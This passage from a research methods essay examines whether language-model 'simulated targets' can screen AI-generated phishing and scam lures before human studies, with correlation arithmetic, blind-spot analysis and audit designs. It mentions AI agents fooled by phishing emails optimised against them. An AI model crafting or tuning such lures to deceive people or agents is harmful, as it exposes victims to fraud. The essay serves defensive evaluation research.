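The other score measures agreement on the size of effects. The best combination got 0.29, which is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score multiplies the ordinary correlation by a penalty for getting the overall level or spread wrong. Without the penalty, a simulator that exaggerated every effect tenfold would get a perfect score. By the basic formula, Simulator X would score only 0.09, even though it ranks the lures perfectly. A simulator with a low score is therefore unsuitable for estimating rates, but it might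 still be able to rank cells.

Liu and colleagues also found that giving participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised agreement with human conclusions from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual thinking, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games. A persona could therefore make a simulated target more realistic for one type of lure and less realistic for another. In a companion report, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), they add that neither larger models nor simple combinations of several models were reliably better. By contrast, in the manipulation study by Wachowiak and colleagues, averaging over several simulated targets brought the results closer to people's.

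Pohl and colleagues similarly found that larger models within a family usually made smaller errors, but newer and more capable models were not always better. The strongest models in these tests, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the best available. Today's best models might do better, but a researcher would have to check this directly rather than infer it from the models' results in mathematics or programming.

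### Can the order be right when the rates are wrong?

A simulator's ranking of lures can be trustworthy even when its rates are wrong, as long as the errors leave stronger lures ahead of weaker ones. The simulator can double every rate, or exaggerate high rates more than low ones, without changing the order. The survey experiments fit this description well, since GPT-4 overestimated effects but still achieved a correlation of 0.85.

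A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that the simulation ranks in the same order as the human results. If simulated and human results both follow a bell curve, that share is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. The share is about 82% for a correlation of 0.85, 67% for 0.5 and 60% for 0.3, compared with 50% for guessing. A drop in correlation from 0.85 to 0.5 removes nearly half of the simulator's advantage over guessing.

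A phishing screen will probably do worse than 0.85, because its cells are more alike than the effects in 70 different experiments, and similar effects are harder to put in order. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation *s* and the simulator adds random errors with a standard deviation *e*. The correlation is then:

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

A correlation of 0.85 means that the spread of the errors, *e*, is about 0.62 times the spread of the effects, *s*. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.63 when the effects in a new set are half as spread out, and to 0.47 when the effects are a third as spread out.

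Ashokkumar and colleagues' second dataset, which covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, supports the same conclusion. Megastudies are large experiments that each compare many treatments, which is closer to what a screen does. The correlations were lower in this dataset, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so the difficulty isn't limited to language models. Experts asked to pick the ten most dangerous lures from 480 might do no better than a model, and would take longer.

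Real behavior seems harder to predict than survey answers. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a review of the field, the correlations in Hewitt and colleagues' project were low for field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu had more success with 276 field experiments in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025). Their accuracy was about 78%, according to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on language models as interviewers. The two results are compatible because a model can often predict an experiment's conclusion without accurately predicting the size of the effect. The 78% is hard to judge without a baseline. If three quarters of the experiments had reached the same kind of conclusion, always guessing that conclusion would have been right 75% of the time.

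The same review reports low correlations for differences between demographic groups, such as whether a treatment works better on women than on men. In the running example, a simulator might rank the ten lures reasonably well for office staff but be poor at predicting which work better on older people. Human responses do differ between groups. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US showed a significant difference. It would therefore be unwise to drop a whole target group because its simulated scores were low.

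Overall, the data show that simulated rankings contain real information about human results, often more than one would expect from the simulated rates. But some errors differ from cell to cell, as with Gemini's response to wording, and these change the order. Without human results for its own kind of lure, a research team would be rash to plan on a correlation above about 0.5. At that level, the screen is clearly better than choosing cells at random, but it puts about one pair of cells in three in the wrong order.

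A team can also test a simulator before committing to it by trying a few lures whose human results are already known. In Czybik and colleagues' study, employees clicked on personalized emails about 1.7 times as often as on generic ones. In Heiding and colleagues' study, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. A simulated target that can't reproduce even these differences is not worth running on 480 cells. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the published results may be in the model's training data and the gaps are much larger than most of those a screen has to detect.

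## Which dangerous attacks would a simulated target miss?

A screen misses a dangerous cell when people would comply but the simulated target doesn't. Researchers have measured some of the likely causes, mostly in customer service and ordinary chatbot use. The other likely causes are inferred from things people have and the simulated target lacks, but nobody has tried the same lures on both to see how much those differences matter.

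| Blind spot | Lures a screen may underrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No voice or familiar relationship | Calls in a relative's cloned voice | Argued |
| No tiredness, workload or divided attention | Messages that arrive at a busy moment | Argued |
| No week of growing trust | Romance and investment scams | Argued |
| Wariness from safety training, and too much knowledge | Well-known scams that still work on people | Partly measured, outside scams |
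| Poor imitation of some groups | Lures aimed at those groups | Measured in customer service |
| Tactics newer than the training data | Scams built on new habits or technology | Argued |
| Attackers stronger than any used to check the simulator | The best lures of the newest models | Argued |

### What a text conversation leaves out

In the human study of scam calls, the most successful call used the cloned voice of a sister in distress. A simulated target that reads the transcript has no sister and can't hear the distress in the voice. *VishBox v2* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated voice phishing across 571 rounds, and an evaluation by police experts supported the realism of the procedure. This is evidence that the simulated calls unfold like real ones, but it doesn't show that the simulated victim gives in when a person would.

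Text-only screening can still compare scripts. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* describes its simulation as a model of the script, not of its delivery. But a mediocre script in a familiar voice may be more dangerous than a good script in a stranger's voice, and text-only screening would rank the good script as more dangerous.

Simulated targets may also miss attacks that work because people are distracted. A language model processes the whole message every time, including the sender's address, while someone clearing their inbox before a meeting may read only the first line. No study seems to have compared simulated and human targets under fatigue or a heavy workload. The nearest evidence is *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which turned 15 human studies into 30 tests and ran them on twelve models. Average scores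 ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The paper left out studies that needed physical settings, sensory manipulation or long-term records, which are the ones most likely to show the effects of fatigue.

Li and colleagues also told some simulated people to weigh effort and convenience against risk, as people with limited attention do. This raised scores on the behavior tests by about three points, but those scores are hard to interpret because they rise with the size of the simulated effect, even when the effect in people was small. A model told that it is in a hurry also still processes the sender's address, which a hurried person might overlook.

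Trust that grows over days or weeks is also hard to simulate. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* stopped conversations after ten turns and acknowledges that a month of contact might bring out other strategies. A screen could allow 500 turns, but a simulated week takes minutes, and the victim model has the complete transcript. A person who has chatted with a new friend every evening has a feeling about the friend but only a vague memory of what they wrote on Monday. The human study of week-long friendships suggests that the feeling can be enough.

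### Spotting the scam too easily

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated victims explicitly identified the scam in 33% to 38% of conversations, depending on the language. There is no human figure for the same conversations, so we can't tell whether people would have identified the scam less often. *Fraud-R1* (2025) tested 15 models on fraud attempts, both as advisers and in role-play, and found that detection varied considerably between models, settings and languages. Fake job postings were especially hard to detect.

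Whether a simulated target is fooled can depend even more on the type of attack than on the model. In Miao and colleagues' simulated office, a single attacker's password-stealing emails failed every time in all four settings. Emails that tried to deliver malware succeeded 42% to 84% of the time. Real office workers do give away passwords, so a first-stage test with these simulated recipients would screen out a type of attack that works on people.

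Safety training may not be the only cause. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that a language model also knows more than most of the people it plays. The study took 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and compared the user's real next message with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

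Luna's pushback depended on whether the chatbot was right. Luna pushed back after 21% of the challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those it judged incorrect. Real users pushed back at similar rates in both cases (19% and 24%). Luna sometimes even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

Scams depend on false statements, so if simulated targets dispute falsehoods that people let pass, tests that use them will underestimate the danger of lures that rest on a checkable lie, such as a tax rule that doesn't exist. This is an inference from ordinary chats, and Huang did not plan in advance to compare correct and incorrect replies. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models showed the same tendency to dispute falsehoods.

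A screen that uses simulated targets is at least as likely to miss an old scam as a clever new trick, if the scam still fools people and every language model has been trained on descriptions of it.

### What simulated customers get wrong

The best comparisons between live simulated users and people come from customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order and a language model plays the customer. People in four countries also played the customer, in 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The agent was always GPT-4o.

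On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with Americans.

The study's design partly explains the first result, which looks alarming because a screen would reject any cell with no successes. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as those with no success in five simulated runs, so any success with people had to count as an underestimate. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about one time in three. The design is less able to explain the overestimate on moderate tasks. The average success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so further simulated runs would probably have raised the simulated 60%, moving it further from the human result. Both findings rest on only three tasks per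 level.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves by misunderstanding or skipping part of the task. In a scam, such confusion could protect someone who never finds the attachment, or expose someone who misreads a warning.

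*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, of 451 people and 31 simulators across 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more polite and gave more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated scam victim with the same habits would volunteer details that an attacker would have to work to get from a real person.

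Models are also poor at simulating uncooperative people. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had models continue 300 real meetings and debates, then counted behaviors such as evasive answers, interruptions and changes of subject. People did these things fairly often, but they were nearly absent from the simulated versions, particularly when a model wrote thirty turns at once. People commonly use an evasive "maybe" to avoid a stranger's request without a confrontation. If the simulated target never does this, the test will miss an attacker's skill at bringing people back to the point.

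### Customers who could walk away

Participants in τ-bench studies play a customer whose goal the researchers have chosen, so they can't decide that they don't want the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

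Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each, asked a language model to write the parent's next message, and compared it with the real one. A second model placed both messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too keen for parents who eventually bought and 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and considering the purchase in 21.9% of their real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, when a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

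The share of non-buyers about to decide was the same in both, at 4.3%. The simulation overstated interest but not purchases. This supports the stricter definition of success that Tewari and colleagues use in PhishSim. A screen that counts signs of interest would be more prone to the error Chen found.

Chen next added an instruction allowing the simulated parent to be uninterested, impatient or silent. The errors became +0.10 steps for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, and Chen concludes that the instruction had merely moved the error from one group to the other. That seems too harsh, because the simulator has only the conversation to work from, not the parent's private intentions. Two parents can write the same things up to that point when only one of them will go on to buy. Even a perfect simulator would have to simulate both in the same way, so on average the simulated parent would seem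 too keen compared with the one who leaves and too reluctant compared with the one who buys.

A screen needs only the average for a cell. Weighted by the real share of buyers (28%), the average error fell from about +0.31 steps to +0.02. For a screen, then, the instruction would have been a large improvement. (Language models assigned all the labels, and nobody has checked them against human judgments.)

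### How far this carries over to scams

In customer service, the user wants the conversation to succeed and the agent is honest, whereas a scam target ought to refuse. Training a model to be helpful should make it too compliant in both settings, but only a scam triggers its caution about fraud, which makes it less compliant. We can therefore infer little from customer service simulations about which effect is stronger in a scam. In the manipulation study by Wachowiak and colleagues, which is closer to a scam, simulated targets were harder to influence than people.

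Chen's sales conversations are the closest of the customer studies to social engineering, because the agent wanted something the customer could refuse and real money was at stake. Their results probably apply best to lures that look like ordinary business, such as a recruiter's questions or an investment offer. I suspect a simulated target is generally too obliging until something looks like a scam, and too strict afterwards.

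 That would make a screen overrate businesslike lures and underrate recognizable ones, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Older people and other groups

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of Americans. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human success was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among young adults in India, Nigeria and Kenya, the gap was 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points, respectively.

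The gap widened only slightly with age. For speakers of Standard American English, it was 13.0 points at ages 18 to 34 and 14.5 at 55 and over. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was 18.9 and 20.5, though the older group had only 22 people. The study compared every group with the same generic simulated customer, so it shows whom that customer resembles but not how well a model would imitate a 75-year-old if told to. The claim that models poorly imitate the older people targeted by scams therefore still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement.

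Writing style may be a better guide than age to which people a simulated target represents poorly. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations in *Real or Robotic?* and found that models are best at imitating people who write like them. People who answer in misspelled fragments are probably among those whom simulated targets represent worst.

### New tactics and stronger attackers

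The AI email agents in *AgentPhishing* could do well on old phishing emails and still miss new ones or comply with them. The researchers produced the new emails with a program that used the agents' responses as feedback. The successful emails were therefore tailored to those agents, and a person might find them absurd. A team that refines its lures against a simulated target before the human study could likewise end up with lures that fool the simulated target but not people.

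A new tactic could plausibly work on people but fail on the simulated target, because the target's training data contains no record of how people react to it. A scam built on a payment app launched last month might be an example. Researchers can't estimate how often this happens without results from human participants for new tactics.

Stronger attackers pose a similar problem. Seshadri and colleagues checked simulated customers with one agent, GPT-4o, and Chen used a single sales agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with a second agent and found that the simulators ranked in largely the same order, which is mildly reassuring. But if a new model succeeds through a skill earlier models lacked, such as noticing when someone is about to leave, past agreement between simulated and human targets doesn't show whether the simulated target responds to that skill.

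### When the simulated target always says yes

A target that is too compliant creates a different problem. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The wording expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence. These are the rates of reliance for college mathematics:

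| Confidence in the wording | People | Phi 3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 94.8% | 9.2% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

Phi relied on nearly everything and Qwen on almost nothing, so most of a difference that was obvious in people did not show up in either model. These are small models, but larger ones also did poorly. The best of the larger models was off by an average of 8.3 percentage points when predicting differences between subjects, while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6.

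Suppose that, in the running example, the simulated target complies in all fifty conversations in 100 of the 480 cells, and that 15 of those 100 cells are dangerous to people. Their scores are tied, so ten cells must be chosen from them at random, and on average only 1.5 of the ten will be dangerous. The confirmation study then assigns an average of 1,700 of its 2,000 participants to cells that are not dangerous. Two attackers with human compliance rates of 10% and 30% could also get the same score from the simulated target.

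False alarms can also cause misses, because only ten cells go on to human testing. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost the same. A screen with this bias would fill its ten places with pushy attackers and leave out patient ones that might do better with people.

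### Repairing the simulator

The easiest remedy is to use several victim models, because results from a single one are hard to trust. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. But if one victim complies 30% of the time and two others never do, the 10% average hides the 30% rate, which matters to a researcher looking for missed cells. Adding models also doesn't help with errors they all share. Zhou and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators can't replace a check with people.

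Personas built from real interviews have reproduced survey answers well. Li and colleagues consider them promising but did not test them on security decisions. Interviews would probably help most with target groups, where they could replace stereotypes with actual habits. They would help less with distraction, because people who aren't distracted during the interview may describe how they act when they are being careful.

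Describing simulated people in more detail can also backfire. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, real people disclosed more when a website linked to its privacy policy. Simulated people whose description included their attitude to security gave false information at least 99 times in 100, with or without the link. When the description was about the situation at hand, they gave false information 100 times in 100 without the link and 21 times in 100 with it.

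Early attempts to train simulators on human transcripts have had poor results. Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on real meetings and debates. The trained model matched people's overall score for cooperativeness, but it repeated itself far too much. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized simulators, which scored 47 to 67 on a 100-point index of similarity to people, while the best general model scored 76. Those four were small models that had not been trained on the customer service conversations in the test, so their low scores are weak evidence against training on transcripts.

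For scams, the main obstacle is that transcripts of real victims are scarce. Transcripts of scam-baiters are a poor substitute because scam-baiters only pretend to be fooled. Confirmation studies could supply better transcripts over time, if researchers keep some back for testing.

Changing the prompt is easy, and it corrected the average in Chen's study, but it worked poorly in other studies. Kamoi and colleagues asked for difficult behavior at the rate seen in people and often got far too much of it. Huang instructed Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, but it still disputed 52% of incorrect challenges, down from 54%. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025), which describes a tool for teaching people about scams, prompted its simulated target to be kind and understanding so that it would fall for scams more easily. That suits a demonstration,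 but in a screening test the success rate would largely reflect the instruction.

Even with these changes, a text model has no real family and doesn't get tired. For voice calls and long friendships, it would be sounder to skip the simulated screen and test people directly. Doing this for every combination would be too expensive. If two of the ten lures were voice calls, they would require 96 cells and 19,200 participants. Testing both calls with two attacker models, on a mixed group of adults, would take 800 participants. Such a small study couldn't compare target groups or rank all twelve attackers, but it would measure a danger that can't be measured with simulated targets. The researchers should report the remaining voice cells as unmeasured, whatever their transcripts scored.

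## Which attacks should go on to people, and how can wrong rejections be found?

A simulated target with blind spots will reject some cells that are dangerous to people. A researcher can estimate roughly how many before recruiting anyone, using the measures doctors use for a medical test:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cells that the screen sends forward.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cells that it rejects.
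- Positive predictive value is the share of forwarded cells that are dangerous.
- Negative predictive value is the share of rejected cells that are harmless.

Suppose that 24 of the 480 cells are dangerous, meaning that people's compliance rate exceeds a level the researchers fixed in advance. Suppose also that the budget for the confirmation study is now enough to test the 48 highest-scoring cells, rather than ten as in the earlier example. At 200 participants per cell, the study needs 9,600 people.

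### What a given correlation catches

Taylor and Russell (1939) worked out this problem for employers who choose applicants by a test score and want to know how many will do well in the job. Their method assumes that scores and true results are jointly normal (roughly, that both follow bell curves and rise together) with a correlation *r*. The top 10% of scores then start 1.28 standard deviations above the average score, and the most dangerous 5% of cells start 1.645 standard deviations above the average true result.

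A cell whose true danger is *y* gets a score of *r* × *y* on average, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²). Its chance of going forward is therefore:

Φ((*r* × *y* − 1.28) / √(1 − *r*²))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With a correlation of 0.45, the screen has a Φ(−0.61), or 27%, chance of catching a cell that only just counts as dangerous (*y* = 1.645), and a 43% chance of catching a much more dangerous one (*y* = 2.5). The average over all levels of danger above 1.645, weighted by how common each one is, is 34.8%, so the screen catches about 24 × 0.348 = 8.4 of the 24 cells. With a correlation of 0.85, the two chances are 59% and 95%, the average is 77.8%, and the screen catches about 18.7 of the 24.

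| | Correlation 0.45 | Correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cells sent forward | 8 | 19 |
| Harmless cells sent forward | 40 | 29 |
| Dangerous cells rejected | 16 | 5 |
| Harmless cells rejected | 416 | 427 |
| Sensitivity | 8/24 = 33% | 19/24 = 79% |
| Specificity | 416/456 = 91% | 427/456 = 94% |
| Positive predictive value | 8/48 = 17% | 19/48 = 40% |
| Negative predictive value | 416/432 = 96% | 427/432 = 99% |

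Choosing 48 cells at random would catch 2.4 dangerous ones on average, so even the weaker screen catches more than three times as many as chance would. Its negative predictive value of 96% is only slightly better than the 95% from rejecting cells at random, because only 5% of cells are dangerous. The "no effect" baseline in the study by Shao and colleagues matched many human results for a similar reason.

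The most dangerous cells are wrongly rejected less often than the average dangerous cell, but still too often. In a grid of 480 cells, the most dangerous one typically lies about three standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.45, it goes on to human testing only a little over half the time.

Taylor and Russell found that a test becomes more useful to an employer as the employer accepts fewer applicants. The same is true of a screen if we look only at the cells that go forward. At a correlation of 0.45, sending ten cells instead of 48 raises the positive predictive value from 17% to 27%, but finds only about three of the 24 dangerous cells. An employer can tolerate turning away good applicants. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, from the documentation for the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, gives an example in which 70% of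 those hired succeed, although the test picked out only 28% of the people who would have succeeded.

### Rare and small effects

Hullman and colleagues argue that simulating first and testing people afterwards gains less when true effects are rare and small. An example from Taylor and Russell supports the point about rarity. Half of all employees are successful, and a hiring test has a correlation of 0.50 with success. Hiring the top-scoring tenth of applicants raises the success rate to 84%. If only one in twenty employees were successful, as with the dangerous cells here, the same test and selectivity would give a success rate of 19%.

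Small effects are hard to screen for because a small bias in the simulator can outweigh them. Hullman and colleagues cite a project by Manning and others in which simulated experiments correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. A screen can easily rank a lure that raises compliance by two points below one favored by the simulator's bias.

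The sums also depend on using the right correlation. The two values used here are close to published ones, but 0.45 resembles the forecasters' correlation for individual people's changes of belief, while 0.85 comes from comparing the average effects of survey treatments. A screen compares cell averages, so a correlation for single conversations can't simply go into the formula. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) shows how far accuracy about individuals can diverge from accuracy about treatment effects. Three language models predicted individuals' answers about climate change with average errors of 24 to 26 points, hardly worse than the 23 to 24 of two conventional statistical models, but this similarity didn't extend to the treatment effects. Choosing the simulator settings that best matched individuals made the estimates of treatment effects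 less accurate.

The simulator also has to be checked on the outcome it will be used to predict. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), which compares simulators with more resource-intensive reference tests of engineering-style designs, found that checking a simulator on one measure and then relying on it for another could lead to much worse design choices. A correlation based on how convincing people find an email is therefore a poor substitute for one based on clicks.

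### Why testing only the high scorers hides the misses

Suppose the researchers test only the 48 selected cells on people. They find eight dangerous cells, all of which the screen sent forward, so its sensitivity appears to be 8/8, or 100%. The screen's true sensitivity is 33%, but the researchers can't discover this from those 48 cells alone.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives the scan a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%.

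The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate among the checked patients in each group to the whole group. Of the 75 checked patients with abnormal scans, 50 had cancer, which gives about 67 cancers among all 100. Of the 40 checked patients with normal scans, 5 had cancer, which gives 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

For a screen in which every forwarded cell goes to people, the correction becomes:

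corrected sensitivity = *D* / (*D* + *R* × *d*/*a*)

*D* is the number of dangerous cells among those sent forward, *R* is the number of cells rejected, *a* is the number of rejected cells in the audit sample, and *d* is the number of audited cells that prove dangerous. Without an audit, *a* is zero and the formula is undefined.

The correction works only if nothing except the screen's result influenced which cells people saw. This assumption can't be tested from the data (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). If a researcher picks rejected lures for the audit because they look suspiciously good, the audit will probably contain too many dangerous cells and make the screen look worse than it is. Picking them with a random number generator avoids this. If the results of several simulators together determine which cells go forward, the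 correction has to use their combined results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three tests.

The audit must also use the same outcome as the confirmation study. De Groot and colleagues discuss a trial of a simple test for elbow fractures in which patients who failed the test got an X-ray, while most of those who passed got only a phone call about a week later. Treating the two as equivalent made a passed test look better at ruling out a fracture than it was. A team would make the same mistake if it counted clicks in the selected cells but saved money by only surveying people about the rejected ones.

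The confirmation study will underestimate how well the simulator's scores correlate with human results, because the selected cells all have similar scores. If the correlation over the whole grid is 0.45, it will be about 0.20 among the top 48 cells.

### How many rejected cells to audit

With 16 dangerous cells among the 432 rejected, a random audit of 30 contains 1.1 of them on average. These are the possible results:

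| Dangerous cells in the audit | Probability | Estimated number missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 14 | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 29 | 22% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 43 or more | 16% or less |

The formula is correct, but the sample is too small to give a stable estimate. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies. If one of those patients had cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would rise from 77% to 87%.

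An audit of 30 cells that finds no dangerous ones is therefore weak evidence that the screen works. This happens about 31% of the time with the weaker screen and 70% of the time with the stronger one, even though the stronger one misses five cells. When an audit of *n* cells finds no dangerous ones, the upper 95% limit on their share of the pool is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 9.5% for 30 cells. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, here 10%. The formula assumes a very large pool, and *Missing data as data* points out that finding zero means more when the sample covers most of the population. For a pool of 432, the exact limit is 39 dangerous cells, or 9.0%.

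*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a cancer study, shows how much this arithmetic can matter. A search found 981 molecular markers that seemed to be absent from normal tissue. After the researchers accounted for the number of normal samples and each marker's rarity, only eight had good evidence of absence under one of their criteria.

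Bringing the limit below 2% takes about 150 cells by the same formula, or 122 by the exact calculation, as long as none of them is dangerous. At 200 participants per cell, 122 cells need 24,400 people, more than twice as many as in the confirmation study.

Even if only 2% of the 432 rejected cells were dangerous, the weaker screen would have missed about as many dangerous cells as the eight it caught. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, study software that helps researchers decide which papers to read, and warn that a low rate of relevant papers in a large unread pile can still mean many missed papers. They test whether the sample rules out a sensitivity below a chosen target. To claim with 95% confidence that the screen caught at least half of the dangerous cells, having found eight, a team must rule out nine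 or more misses. That again takes an audit of 122 cells that finds no dangerous ones.

With 16 dangerous cells in the pool, such an audit would almost certainly find at least one. It would contain four or five, giving a corrected sensitivity of 36% or 31%, close to the true value.

False alarms in the human tests can inflate this estimate. At the usual 5% level, a harmless lure will look significantly worse than the control about one time in forty. An audit of 30 cells, of which 29 or so are harmless, would therefore produce 0.7 false alarms on average, nearly as many as the real finds. Each would raise the estimate of missed cells by about 14, so a team should retest any audited cell that looks dangerous on new participants before counting it in the estimate.

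An audit can also sample some score ranges more heavily than others, provided the team records each cell's chance of being drawn. At a correlation of 0.45, about ten of the 16 missed cells are among the 144 just below the cut-off, and about six are among the remaining 288. Drawing 15 cells from each band would sample the upper band at twice the rate of the lower one, while leaving some chance of finding an old scam that scored near zero because the simulated target recognized it.

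Chemists have used a similar idea on a far larger scale. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search in which Lyu and colleagues scored 138 million compounds by computer. The share of tested compounds that worked in the laboratory fell almost steadily as the score worsened, and they used that curve to estimate that one in every 873 compounds would bind to the target with at least a given strength. A phishing team with human results at high, middle and low scores could estimate the total number of dangerous cells in the same way.

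Ethics boards may react differently to an audit than to a confirmation study. De Groot and colleagues note that doctors consider it unethical to give low-risk patients a dangerous scan just to check a cheaper test. But rejected lures should mostly be weak, so they are unlikely to harm participants more than selected lures would. It is harder for a board to decide whether finding one or two dangerous cells justifies deceiving 6,000 people.

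### Which cells to send forward

There is some evidence for sending on the highest-scoring attacks when the aim is to find the best one. *Fidelity Regret* tested a rule that spends 34% of the budget on accurate tests of a simulator's top designs, then ranks them again by the results. The chosen design fell short of the best achievable by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.305 for accepting the simulator's first choice and 0.034 for using only the accurate test. Choosing the highest scores can work badly for a team that wants to know how many attacks are dangerous. Each lure in the running example appears in 48 cells (12 attacker models × 4 target groups), so if the simulated target is especially susceptible to one lure, attacks using it could fill every place in the human test.

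A quota for each lure type prevents this. With ten types, the team would send the four or five best cells from each on to people. The drug-discovery paper *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* used a similar method. It grouped the 100,000 top-scoring compounds by similarity and inspected the best one from each group, so that the 31 finally chosen would not all be variations on one molecule. Quotas exclude some high-scoring cells, but they protect against a simulator that underrates a whole type of lure, which is the kind of error the evidence on simulated targets suggests.

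A fixed cut-off, such as a simulated compliance rate of at least 10%, is useful for comparing one release with the next. If a new attacker model is more dangerous than its predecessors, more of its cells will pass, whereas a top-48 rule always sends 48. But a cut-off is meaningful only for a particular victim model, because some victim models are much easier to fool than others.

Another option is to test cells on which simulators disagree. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen describe software that selects the papers with the least certain predictions for people to read, because their answers on those papers improve it the most. Similarly, if a cell scores 40% with one victim model and 0% with another, testing it on people would show which model is closer to them. It is sensible to give a few places in the human study to such cells, especially in a team's first study, but this can't find errors that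 all the simulators share.

The last rule skips selection and spreads participants across the whole grid. With 9,600 people, each cell would get 20, which on their own can measure a 10% compliance rate only to within 13 percentage points. A pooled model compensates by estimating each cell partly from its own participants and partly from other cells with the same attacker, lure or target group. Each attacker would have 800 participants and each lure 960, enough to measure their averages to within about two points.

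Hackenburg and colleagues spread their tests thinly in a study of political persuasion. Their 19 models, 707 issues and eight strategies would make over 107,000 combinations, more than the roughly 91,000 conversations they analyzed. They still measured the best strategy's advantage over a basic prompt as 2.3 points, with a margin of less than half a point. Spreading thinly also worked well in *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024), a study of magnetic brain stimulation. In simulated data, one pulse at each of 32 strengths gave an average error of 3.0%, against 6.2% for eight pulses at each of four strengths. The method may work less well for lures, because responses to stimulation follow a smooth curve and responses to lures may not.

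Pooling can miss an unusual cell, in which an ordinary attacker and an ordinary lure happen to work very well on one group, because the model pulls that cell's estimate toward the average. To find such cells, the team could retest every cell in which at least six of the 20 people comply. If dangerous cells have a compliance rate of 30% and all others 10%, this would catch 14 of the 24 dangerous cells, with about five false alarms. That is better than the weaker screen, although the retests would need about 3,800 more participants. If the dangerous cells have a rate of only 20%, retesting would catch about five of them.

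Quotas by lure type plus a random audit seem the best compromise for most teams. Testing 48 selected cells and 30 audited ones would require 15,600 participants, not counting controls, which is about a sixth of the number needed to test every cell.

### Why the winners do worse the second time

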